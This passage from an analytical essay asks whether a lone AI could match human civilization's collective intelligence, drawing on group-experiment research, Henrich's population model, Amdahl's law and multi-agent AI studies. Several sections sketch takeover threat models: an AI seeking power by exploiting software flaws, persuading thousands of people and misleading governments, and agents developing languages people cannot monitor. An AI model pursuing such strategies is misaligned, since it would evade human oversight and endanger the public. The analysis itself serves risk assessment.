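Surprisingly, a group's score was only weakly related to the average intelligence of its members or to that of its cleverest member. Groups did better if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes and if no one dominated the conversation. Henrich and Muthukrishna build partly on this research in their account of the "collective brain". They argue that a group's ability to solve problems depends heavily on how varied its members' thinking is and on the norms for how members deal with one another.

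Later researchers questioned both parts of the finding. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed data from several studies and concluded that the evidence for a single general factor was weak. That year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups and taking turns in conversation had no detectable effect. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies covering more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how members worked together predicted a group's score better than their individual skills did.

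The pooled analysis is the largest body of evidence, but some of the people who proposed the factor carried it out, and the disagreement about IQ is too large to dismiss. It seems safe to say that both the members' ability and the way they work together matter, though nobody has settled how much each does. The claim that clever members hardly matter calls for the most caution. Defenders of the collective-intelligence argument don't need that claim, because step 1 is about what people inherit from their societies, and a team of four strangers in a laboratory inherits the same things as each of its members.

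These studies also cover only the ordinary range of human ability, so they cannot show what happens when one side has a member, or faces an opponent, far more able than everyone else. People often cite a chess game as evidence on that question.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. Microsoft hosted the game, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov played White. His opponents, known as the World, voted on each of their moves, usually with a day to decide. Four young players, Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz, coached the World by recommending moves, which the voters debated on an online forum.

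The game lasted four months and 62 moves. On its tenth move the World tried a new idea that Krush had recommended, which led to a complicated position that neither side could look up in a book. Over the following months Krush, who was 15, turned the forum's analysis into recommendations, which the voters usually followed. The World survived into an endgame in which each side had little more than a queen and some pawns. Krush's recommendation for move 58 did not reach the voters in time. They chose a weaker move, and the World resigned four moves later. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game and admitted that he had been reading the forum.

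In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky suggests that the World lost because human speech is too slow for many brains to combine efficiently. He infers that someone "a little more talented and practiced" than the members of a crowd can beat all of them together.

The first part of this is fair. A good idea on the forum helped only after other people had read it, understood it and voted for it, and the vote of someone who had read nothing counted as much as Krush's. One late message did serious damage at move 58. Kasparov had none of these problems because he could play whatever he worked out.

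But "a little more talented" understates the gap between the best player in the world and a crowd made up mostly of amateurs. Most of them would have lost to him quickly on their own. Together, with good coaches, they made him work harder than any grandmaster had. So the game is also evidence that an organized crowd can play far better than its typical member. The crowd probably played better than its coaches would have separately, though we can't know this, because none of them played Kasparov under the same conditions. Some of the World's strength was also Krush's own, so it is hard to tell how much the rest of the crowd added.

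Kasparov also drew on other people's thinking. He had trained in the Soviet chess system and studied a vast number of other people's games, and he could see what his opponents were planning by reading the forum. Like the World, he had a great deal of cumulative culture behind him.

Chess is also an unusually bad task for a crowd. 50,000 people can divide the analysis, but they have to agree on one move at a time. A country at war can build ships, break codes and train pilots at the same time, and if one of these efforts fails the others continue. A single game is weak evidence anyway, but this difference would remain even if Kasparov had won a hundred.

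### When groups beat their best member

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple programs invent virtual artifacts, and found that groups made more complex ones than any isolated person could in the same amount of time. Groups also put in more total work in that time, since four people working for an hour do four hours of work.

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) compares groups with individuals who had as much time as a whole group. The 570 participants did a task in which they combined items to make better ones. Some worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each, and others in groups of two or four. Some worked alone for one long session, and others worked alone in four 25-minute sessions on separate days. Those who worked alone over four days did best. Derex and colleagues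 suggest that a solitary worker remembers her failed attempts, whereas a chain passes on only part of what its members have tried. They also suggest that people in groups waste effort by solving the same problem twice, and that one long session is tiring.

This result is a problem for the collective-intelligence argument because part of a human group's advantage is that it can put in more hours than one person before a deadline. An AI that thinks much faster than people could put in as many hours of thought as a group while having the memory of a single mind. It would still face Chollet's bottlenecks whenever it had to wait for a physical experiment.

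The amount of contact between a group's members matters as well as its size. In the 2015 experiment, large groups did best when their members had only some contact with one another. Henrich and Muthukrishna explain that full contact can hurt because everyone sees and copies the best early solution, so nobody develops an alternative that starts worse but could end up better. They give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of cars built in the United States in 1900 and nearly disappeared for a century after Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range.

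Together with the paper planes and the chess game, these experiments suggest that a group will beat its best member if people can try different things at once and easily see which attempt worked. They may not need to know why it worked. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* describes chains of learners who steadily improved a physical device without understanding it, and who improved it no faster when they could pass on their theories. A group is likely to lose its advantage if everyone has to attend to everything, or if it can act on only one plan and has no reliable way to choose that plan.

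It is uncertain how far these results apply to a civilization. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* acknowledges that the results depend partly on the task, so a different task could have made groups look better or worse. Derex and colleagues think no experiment can test whether culture achieves more than one isolated person could in a lifetime, because experiments are much shorter than lives. Like the stranded explorers, the participants who worked "alone" had already learned from their culture.

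Societies can probably do more than these experiments suggest, since a laboratory group has no specialists, no libraries and no time to build institutions. But the experiments also make cooperation easier than it usually is. Most participants had the same goal, nobody gained by misleading the others, and everyone could see from a computer or a tape measure who had done best. Governments facing a dangerous AI would have no such score, and the AI might have good reason to mislead them about which of their responses were working.

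## Mathematical models of collective knowledge, applied to people and to AI copies

Laboratory groups are small and meet for a few hours, so they can't show what happens to a skill that thousands of people pass on for centuries, or to one that a company deploys in thousands of copies of the same program. Mathematical models can deal with those cases, but only by simplifying heavily, and some simplifications suit people better than software.

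### How many learners a skill needs

The model Henrich built to explain Tasmania is a formula for how a community's average skill changes from one generation to the next. Suppose that N people in each generation learn to make fishing nets, and we can score their skill. Every learner tries to copy the best net-maker of the older generation. The copying loss, α, is how far the most common result falls below her score. The spread, β, is how much the learners' results vary.

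The formula takes three steps.

1. The best net-maker in a population of N is better than the average one by β ln N. Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which grows slowly, from 6.9 for a thousand people to 13.8 for a million.
2. The average learner falls short of the best net-maker by α − βε. The constant ε, about 0.577, comes from the Gumbel distribution, the lopsided curve that Henrich assumed for the results. Its long tail of unusually good results pulls the average a little above the most common result.
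3. If everyone copied the best net-maker perfectly, the average would rise by β ln N. Imperfect copying takes away α − βε, so the average changes by

−α + β(ε + ln N)

The community improves if this is positive and loses skill if it is negative. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives the smallest population that can keep the skill:

N = exp(α/β − ε)

where exp means 2.718 raised to the power in the brackets. With β = 1 and α = 7, the answer is about 616 people. Only about one learner in 1,100 does better than the person she copied, so a village of 50 net-makers would get steadily worse. With α = 3.5, about 19 people are enough. Halving the copying loss therefore does as much for the skill as having a population 33 times larger.

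N is the number of people who learn the skill. Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, left out children, older people and whichever sex did not do the task, and arrived at about 800. He also assumed that α and β stay the same however good people become. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) instead let the time and effort needed to learn a skill vary, and concluded that they limit how much a culture can accumulate. For example, a modern physicist spends many years learning what others already know before she can add anything.

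### What critics doubt about the model

Most of the criticism concerns the assumption that everybody copies the best person. Henrich and colleagues defend this assumption as cautious, because a small population that loses skill even when every learner finds the best teacher will lose more when some learners don't.

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, accepts this defense for cases of loss but points out that the same assumption is generous for cases of gain. He tested a related simulation that Adam Powell and colleagues had used to explain the spread of modern human behavior. When learners chose teachers at random or copied whatever was most common, a larger population had little or no effect on skill. Even when learners preferred skilled teachers, a community of 1,000 could sustain hardly more skill than one of 250. Anyone who uses Henrich's formula to predict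 what a million AI copies would achieve is predicting a gain, so this criticism applies to them more than to Henrich.

Vaesen also replaced the Gumbel curve with the bell curve, on which the best people are less exceptional. Henrich's result still held, although populations became less sensitive to a fall in size. The formula's numbers therefore depend on the shape of the curve, and we should treat 616 and 19 as illustrations.

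In Henrich's model, learners can also choose whom to copy from the whole population. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, limited learners to social networks of realistic size and found that population size had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions. The number of people each learner knew and the errors they made in copying usually mattered more. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reviews the wider evidence and reports that cultural complexity tends to grow with the logarithm of population size, as the ln N term in Henrich's model would suggest, but that neither music nor language clearly evolves faster in larger populations.

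Vaesen and colleagues support their objection about learning from parents with simulations in which population size made no difference if people learned only from their parents. Henrich and colleagues answer that Henrich's original paper had already covered this. If learners copy the best person a share q of the time and their parents the rest of the time, Henrich multiplies the whole formula by q, which slows change but doesn't alter the population needed to avoid loss.

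This answer is weaker than it looks because it assumes that learning from parents involves no loss on average. If q is zero, the formula gives no change, however large α is. But parents' lessons should be about as hard to copy as anyone else's. If they are, the change becomes −α + β(ε + q ln N). The skill that needed 616 people would then need about 380,000 in a community that learned half the time from parents. The critics are therefore right that Henrich's threshold depends on how people choose their teachers, though a higher threshold makes the loss he described in small groups more likely.

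### Copies that lose nothing

A copied program is as good as the original, and Henrich notes that α and β are both zero when copying is perfect. The average skill then never changes, whatever the size of the population, so a million copies retain it no better than one.

*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* gives two reasons why larger groups may have more tools. They contain more inventors, and they are less likely to forget a tool because more people know how to make it. The second reason would not apply to an AI that can copy its knowledge perfectly, which weakens step 2 of the collective-intelligence argument.

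Nearly perfect copying can substitute for a large population by making the loss of skill too slow to matter, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose that α is 0.007 and β is 0.001. Their ratio is still 7, so the formula still requires 616 learners, but a single learner with no one else to learn from would lose only about 0.006 points per generation, compared with 6.4 before. Vaesen similarly objects to measuring a skill's complexity by α/β, since the same ratio can describe both a skill that learners copy badly and one that they copy almost exactly.

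Copying without variation produces no improvement, though, so an AI would have to try new things. Suppose its attempts are as unreliable as those of the net-makers, and one in 1,100 improves on the current version. A village of 50 would lose the skill while waiting for a good result, but an AI could save the current version, discard its failures and try again. One copy making 1,100 attempts in a row would have the same chance of success as 1,100 copies making one attempt each, but would take longer.

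This calculation assumes that the AI can tell which attempt was an improvement, which is easy if the task is to make a program run faster and much harder if the task is to choose a foreign policy. It also assumes that the AI's attempts are independent of one another and that it never has to wait for anything outside the computer.

### How much a thousand opinions are worth

Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same mistakes. People with the same information can do this too. Suppose that 1,000 people guess the length of a bridge and each is typically wrong by 10 meters. If their errors are independent, the guesses that are too high mostly cancel those that are too low, and the average is typically wrong by only about 30 centimeters. If they have all seen the same misleading photograph, most will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging will not remove the shared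 part of the error.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Call the average squared error of a single guess V. The squared error of the average of n guesses contains n terms for each guess's own error, each worth V, and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs of guesses, each worth ρV. Dividing the total by n² gives

V × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

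Independent guesses would give V/n. So n guesses with correlated errors are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, ten AI copies are worth about 3.6 independent opinions, 100 are worth 4.8 and 1,000 are worth 5. However many copies a company adds, they will never be worth more than 1/ρ, which here is 5. The 1,000 guesses about the bridge would be worth no more than this either, and their average would typically be wrong by about 4.5 meters.

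The figure of 0.2 is illustrative rather than measured, and the true value must depend on the question. If a model sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes because it chooses its words partly at random, its copies will make them at different times, and a vote among them will catch most of the errors. If it learned something false in training, every copy will probably repeat it, and the vote won't correct it. Giving the copies different instructions or documents might help with some questions. Using models from several companies might help more, though companies train on much of the same public text.

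People differ from one another for more reasons than AI copies do. Henrich and Muthukrishna list languages, cultural backgrounds, personal experience, formal training and genes, and note that speaking a tonal language such as Mandarin even affects how people perceive sounds. If 50 people from varied backgrounds make errors with a correlation of 0.02, their opinions are worth about 25 independent ones, five times as many as the 1,000 copies provide. This supports the collective-intelligence argument, because a lone AI could not match a varied society's advantage by copying itself.

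But civilization gets this benefit only if it consults varied people and takes their answers seriously. If the correlation among eight billion people were also 0.2, they too would count as only five independent opinions. The correlation among people could rise if they took more of their opinions from the same few AI models, and designers might find ways to lower it among machines. Levy's doubt about whether AIs could simulate human diversity is partly a doubt about how low ρ could be among AIs.

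The formula also applies only when everyone answers the same question and the group averages the answers. If 1,000 copies each repair a different program, they repair 1,000 programs, and their shared habits matter only when the repairs go wrong in the same way.

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of having many copies much less when the goal is to find one good answer than when the answers are averaged. Suppose 1,000 copies each design a wing, the quality of the designs follows a bell curve with a correlation of 0.2 between designs, and a wind tunnel shows which is best. On average, the best design will be about as good as the best from 300 independent designers. The shared part of the error raises or lowers every design equally, but the copies still differ enough for one of them to do very well. If the copies had to vote on a design without testing it, they would do only about as well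 as five independent people.

Shared errors would therefore hurt a lone AI most when it had to judge something it could not test, such as how a government would react to a threat. They would hurt it much less when looking for a flaw in a computer system, because it could try each idea and see which worked.

### What a thousandfold speed-up is worth

Faster thinking can't always shorten tests. Suppose a team spends nine weeks designing a battery and one week charging and discharging test cells. If AI does the design work a thousand times faster, the nine weeks shrink to about an hour and a half, but the week of testing remains. The project takes just over one week instead of ten, so it goes only about 9.9 times faster.

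Engineers use the general version, known as Amdahl's law, to estimate what a faster processor will do for a computer. Let p be the share of the work that speeds up and s the number of times faster it goes. The old job took one unit of time. In the new one, the part that speeds up takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole job therefore goes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. For the battery team, p is 0.9 and s is 1,000. Even if thinking took no time at all, the project could not go more than ten times faster, because a tenth of the work would be unchanged.

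The formula applies to people as well as to AI. Computers do arithmetic far more than a thousand times faster than human clerks did, but research did not speed up a thousandfold, because most of the work was not arithmetic. Bottlenecks could also explain part of the falling returns on scientific research that Holme described.

This formula is the best support for step 3 of the collective-intelligence argument, because it shows how an AI could think enormously faster than people and still be slow to rebuild what they have. Factories, power lines and mines require a lot of work other than thinking, so p is well below 1. A population of copies would face the same limit. With enough equipment, they could run many tests at once, but they could not finish a month-long test in a day.

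How severe the limit is depends on p, and people disagree about its value. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky guessed at a fiftyfold gain from AI researchers who think a thousand times faster. Under Amdahl's law, that gain requires about 98 percent of the work to speed up. In the battery example, testing would have to take less than a day and a half out of ten weeks.

Yudkowsky also guessed that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by at most five times. Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold gain would mean that about 80 percent of the work was waiting for computers. But if 98 percent of the work is thinking, computing is at most 2 percent of it, and faster computers would hardly help. So the two guesses are consistent only if the actual speedup would be tiny, far below the limit of five.

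Both guesses can also be explained by dropping an assumption of Amdahl's law, that the mixture of work is fixed, so that a team with more thinking time does not use it to do less testing. Yudkowsky expected faster researchers to change the mixture by choosing smaller experiments that finished sooner and used less computing power. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with the Cobb–Douglas formula, which raises each input's speed to a power and multiplies the results. Raising 1,000 to the power 0.57 gives about 50, and raising it to the power 0.23 gives about 5. The two powers add up to 0.8, which leaves room for a third input such as data, so both guesses can be true.

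The choice between these formulas matters more than the guesses. With Amdahl's law and a share of 98 percent, AI research could never go more than about 53 times faster, however fast the researchers thought. With the Cobb–Douglas formula, making them another thousand times faster would multiply progress by 50 again. Chollet's claim that bottlenecks will stop an intelligence explosion is plausible if researchers can't get by with fewer or smaller experiments, and weak if they usually can. This probably differs between fields. A programmer can often replace a slow test with a small one, but a drug company can't learn a medicine's five-year effects by watching patients for a week.

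The share p can also rise over time. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that tasks which still require people could become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. Under the formula, if AI does 90 percent of the work a thousand times faster, the whole job gets done about 9.9 times faster. If that share rises to 99 percent, the job gets done about 91 times faster. A company that has automated nine-tenths of its research therefore has a strong reason to automate more of it.

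Genewein and colleagues also consider an intelligence explosion, in which growth could become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the total grows. Taken literally, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a definite date. They say that in real systems something normally slows it long before then, so the curve levels off into an S shape. The automation of AI research has only just begun, and they say nobody knows when such limits would take effect, so the curve may rise a very long way before it levels off.

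For an AI trying to gain power, p would depend on its strategy. If it wanted its own factories, it would have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. Finding weaknesses in software involves almost no waiting. An AI can't make one person read a message faster, but it can talk to many thousands of people at once. The people resisting it would have bottlenecks too. If governments needed a month to agree on a response, better analysis of the threat would not make them agree sooner.

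## Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI agents can now work in groups, so researchers can test whether they benefit from one another as people do. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, and Evans and colleagues expect such collectives to produce the next leap in intelligence. If an AI could get the benefits of a society by running copies of itself, it would need human society less, which would weaken step 3 of the collective-intelligence argument.

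### Two million agents on one website

MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents write posts, comment and vote on one another's contributions. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether this society had any collective intelligence. They say a group has it if the group does better than its best member would alone, without a hierarchy or procedures set beforehand. By this demanding definition, a hospital would not qualify no matter how many patients it cured, because it runs on such procedures.

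The researchers created agents that looked like ordinary MoltBook members, had them post tasks, and waited for others to respond. The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of academic problems that the best models usually get wrong. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 percent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 percent, and many MoltBook agents run on these two models. On MoltBook, at least one comment gave the right answer to four of the questions, or 0.19 percent, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for three. More than 98 percent of the questions received no comments.

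Easier tasks did not get much more attention. In one test, each post asked an elementary arithmetic question, and several comments each supplied one of the facts needed to answer it. Of the 103 posts, 93 got no reply from ordinary members. Twelve replies to the other ten attempted a solution, and eleven were right. In another test, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and add the next one. Of the 50 threads, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, and only six of those continued the count correctly.

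Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, and that the main obstacle is how rarely the agents respond to one another. The arithmetic test supports this, because the agents that took part could combine what others had written. But these results tell us little about what the agents could achieve if they tried to work together. Nobody gave them a reason to answer, and most people on a human social network would probably ignore an exam question too. On the 35 hard questions that attracted comments, MoltBook got three or four right, while the single models got five to seven. That difference is too small to mean much, since GPT-5.2 alone got five of the 35 right in one comparison and three in another.

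The finding could also become outdated quickly. The agents ran on models and software from early 2026, and a developer could instruct every agent to answer its neighbors, a kind of control that no government has over its citizens.

### Teams with a job to do

Agents have more reason to cooperate when somebody gives them a shared task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams of four designs on six kinds of work. In the simplest design, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their results. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated until they agreed. In the fourth, a coordinator ran the team while its members also talked among themselves. Each team had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as a single agent. The nine models came from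 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Kind of work | Single agent's score | Change with worst team design | Change with best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
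| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent in financial analysis counts as a gain of 80.8 percent. On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents.

The extreme cases are easy to explain. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings, and a third the company's operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft takes about three steps, and each depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team had one agent handle the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

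The researchers also found that teams seldom helped once a single agent could do about 45 percent of the tasks, because there was less room to improve and coordination took just as much effort. This threshold is a rough average. One team design did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already scored 62.9 percent. The scores in the table will soon be out of date, since newer models will do better alone. If the threshold holds, teams would then be pointless for many of these tasks, but useful for harder ones that no single agent can do yet. The difference between work that divides easily and work that doesn't should last longer, because it depends more on the task than on the model.

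The equal budget makes this a fair test of whether organization helps, but an AI population's main advantage may be that it can use a larger budget. A company in a hurry might pay for ten agents to finish in a day what would take one agent five days, even if the ten wasted half their effort. Derex and colleagues' comparison of human groups with people who worked alone for as many hours had the same limitation.

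### What teams do with their experts

Human groups do best when they can recognize a good answer, but AI teams seem to have trouble adopting one after they recognize it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put four models in a team, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. On five sets of academic and factual questions, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent below their best member. Telling a team which member was the expert helped only a little, because the other agents still tended to compromise between the expert's view and their own. Larger teams did worse.

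Pappu and colleagues cite older psychological studies in which human teams match their expert if they know who it is. If they don't, they usually do better than their average member but not their best. Pappu and colleagues did not test people, so the comparison is between experiments done decades apart. Still, the AI teams failed to match their expert when they knew who it was, which human teams reliably do.

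One benefit of compromise was resistance to sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage its team, the team's performance hardly suffered, because the other agents diluted bad advice as readily as good advice. This would protect a population of agents against one that had gone wrong, but not against a fault they all shared.

The researchers suspect that the habit comes partly from training that makes models agreeable. If so, developers might remove it by training models to work in teams, and the result could soon be out of date. Some of the models are also old. The survival and election exercises, borrowed from psychology, used only two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The question-answering teams used models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

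### How alike the answers are

Discussion can't add much if every member of a team would have said the same thing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and reported that models repeat themselves and one another. In its main example, 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times, and the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

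Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 80 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a sculptor, appeared in 18 percent (some answers offered several metaphors), and many others were rare. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

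Schaeffer and colleagues also object to how the original study measured similarity. Its baseline was answers to unrelated requests, and any two sentences about time will look alike by that standard. They instead compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs were similar enough to count as converging under the original study's threshold. Pairs in the original study met that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither study gave people the same requests, so we can't say whether models are less varied than people.

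Models can share a metaphor without sharing a mistake, so we can't infer from these figures how strongly the errors of AI copies correlate. The figures do suggest that using models from several companies may add less variety than designers would hope. But changing the wording of the request reliably made the answers more varied, so giving copies different instructions probably helps.

### Building on earlier agents' work

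Cumulative culture also requires agents to keep what earlier ones learned. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) built a small society of different models that did this with mathematical problems. The models proposed solutions and checked one another's work. They stored the solutions that passed these checks in a shared memory and trained on them before the next round. Over the rounds, the models' scores rose by an average of 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, depending on the test. Zhuang also tested the system with parts removed and found that checking by other models mattered most.

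This is the clearest evidence here that groups of AIs can improve over successive rounds, as human societies do over generations. But the models were small, with one to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the society still did worse than single models with more than 70 billion, though it narrowed the gap. Mathematics also suits this method, because a model can often check a solution that it could not have found.

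Zhuang's last step, in which each model in the society trained on the group's stored results, has no close human equivalent. People learn only a small part of the culture they inherit and depend on others for the rest. A large enough model might absorb everything its society had discovered and then no longer need the society. This possibility weakens step 2, which assumes that an AI would keep depending on the same things as people.

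*GlossoGen* (2026) reports a result closer to human inheritance. Only groups of sufficiently strong models could develop their own languages, but weaker models could learn some of these languages from them. Similarly, the Polar Inuit had been unable to reinvent the kayak but adopted it at once when others brought it. The paper also warns that agents might develop languages that people could not monitor. If weak models can learn such a language from strong ones, restricting the strong models would not be enough to stop it from spreading.

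Whether agents build on one another's work seems to depend heavily on their circumstances. In the simulated societies of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents extended one another's creations and set up rules and institutions only when environmental pressure, cognitive limits and a stock of shared artifacts reinforced one another. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped developing. The paper concludes that neither scale nor intelligence nor creativity is enough by itself. This agrees with the results from MoltBook, but it also means designers can look for the right circumstances, whereas human societies had to arrive at theirs by accident.

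### A debate inside one model

All these experiments assume that we can tell one agent from several. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, with similar models not trained to do this. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the reasoning on 8,262 problems and count signs of conversation, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective, or objecting to an earlier idea. The reasoning models showed far more of these signs, even when their answers were no longer than those of the other models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask itself a question and answer it.

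Gemini also judged how many distinct voices took part, their personalities and their expertise. The researchers tested this ability on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini estimated the number of speakers well, and attributed the words to the right person 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four. This shows that it can separate real voices, but not that a model's reasoning contains separate voices, since a reader could probably also sort one person's diary into several characters if asked to.

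The researchers then intervened in a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They split its internal activity into thousands of patterns and found one that was active when a speaker in a conversation expressed surprise, as in "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, raised its accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Weakening the pattern reduced accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening the pattern also produced more questions, changes of perspective and disagreement.

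This is good evidence that something connected with surprise improves the model's reasoning, but less clear evidence that conversation does. The model also checked its results about six more times per puzzle. People working alone say "wait, that's wrong" without imagining a companion, and a model that learned from human writing may express self-correction as dialogue because people usually correct one another in dialogue. In their statistical analysis, the researchers attributed only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, but that estimate depends on whether they measured the right habits.

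Their training experiments are a better test. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for right answers and correct format, and it began to question and contradict itself more often. Models that had first studied dialogues learned faster than models that had first studied the same solutions as monologues. After 40 steps of training, the dialogue group solved about 38 percent of the puzzles and the monologue group 28 percent. The Qwen model that had studied neither eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues, but by taking up the same conversational habits, so its success doesn't show that a model could do as well without them.

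Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. Evans and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. That claim goes well beyond what an intervention in one small model on arithmetic puzzles can show. Evans and colleagues take the result as support for the view that intelligence is social, even inside a single machine.

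Someone who fears a lone AI could draw the opposite lesson from this result. Levy thought scientists needed rivals to expose their mistakes, and that an AI might therefore have reason to keep people around. A model that can supply its own rivals has less reason to do so, and it is still a lone AI because it needs no other system's cooperation. These rivals may not be very good, because they share all their training. But they bring part of collective intelligence inside the model, which still depends on power stations and factories outside it. The result therefore weakens the claim that a lone AI would think badly more than the claim that it would lack power.

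The general finding may also hold for the newer models that have since surpassed these. Developers still train models by rewarding correct answers, which should encourage a model to argue with itself if that helps it find them. But the written reasoning might change if models found shorter ways to think. In the Qwen experiment, the model learned late in training to reach its answers with fewer changes of perspective.

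### People and AI together

Civilization would probably have AI of its own when facing a rival AI. *Machine Culture*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, predicts that future progress will depend on competition between groups that combine people and machines. Such groups might have the strengths of both, but experiments pairing one person with one AI system suggest that this is hard to achieve.

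In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people, AI and the two combined. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two standards for judging such results. *Augmentation* means a person does better with AI than without it, and *synergy* means the combination does better than either alone. Although the pooled experiments showed augmentation, on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse, for example by overruling correct advice.

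The results also varied with the kind of task and the date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that combinations showed losses in making decisions and gains in creating content, while the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear gain or loss. Most of the AI systems were of an older kind that classifies or predicts instead of writing text, so one might have expected chatbots to produce different results.

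Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this with 420 newer papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's results normally vary. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, so a typical person with AI would beat about 70 percent of people without it. But the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In the 2024 analysis, the figures were 0.64 better and 0.23 worse.

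Caution is warranted because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, and the experiments differed greatly. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Using the higher-scoring partner in each experiment as the benchmark also makes synergy look rarer than it is, because some of those partners scored higher by luck and a real manager would have to choose in advance. Since peer review takes time, many of the AI systems must have been out of date by October 2026. But the same pattern has now appeared with two kinds of AI, which makes it less likely to disappear with the next model.

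These findings are some evidence against the partnerships between people and agents that Evans and colleagues expect to be productive. They are weaker evidence against the collective-intelligence argument, because an experiment with one person and one AI on one task leaves out most of what a civilization does. For example, a person who adds nothing to a diagnosis may still own the hospital. But as AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person will more often make the result worse.

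How people and AI work together seems to affect their results. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyzed the earlier experiments, suggests that people contribute more when they get explanations from the AI and find out whether their decisions were right. Neither analysis can show that these practices caused the improvement. Dividing the work is the more promising idea, but it produces synergy only if people still do some parts of the task better.

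## Scenarios in which many AI systems act together

The collective-intelligence argument concerns an AI that acts alone. Many people who fear AI reply that powerful AI systems will not be alone, which makes step 1 a reason for concern. If people owe most of their power to large groups that share knowledge and build on it, a large group of AI agents might gain power in the same way, even if no agent were cleverer than a clever person. But the group would need enough members with a common aim, and a way to get the factories, money and weapons that people control.

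### What copies have that people lack

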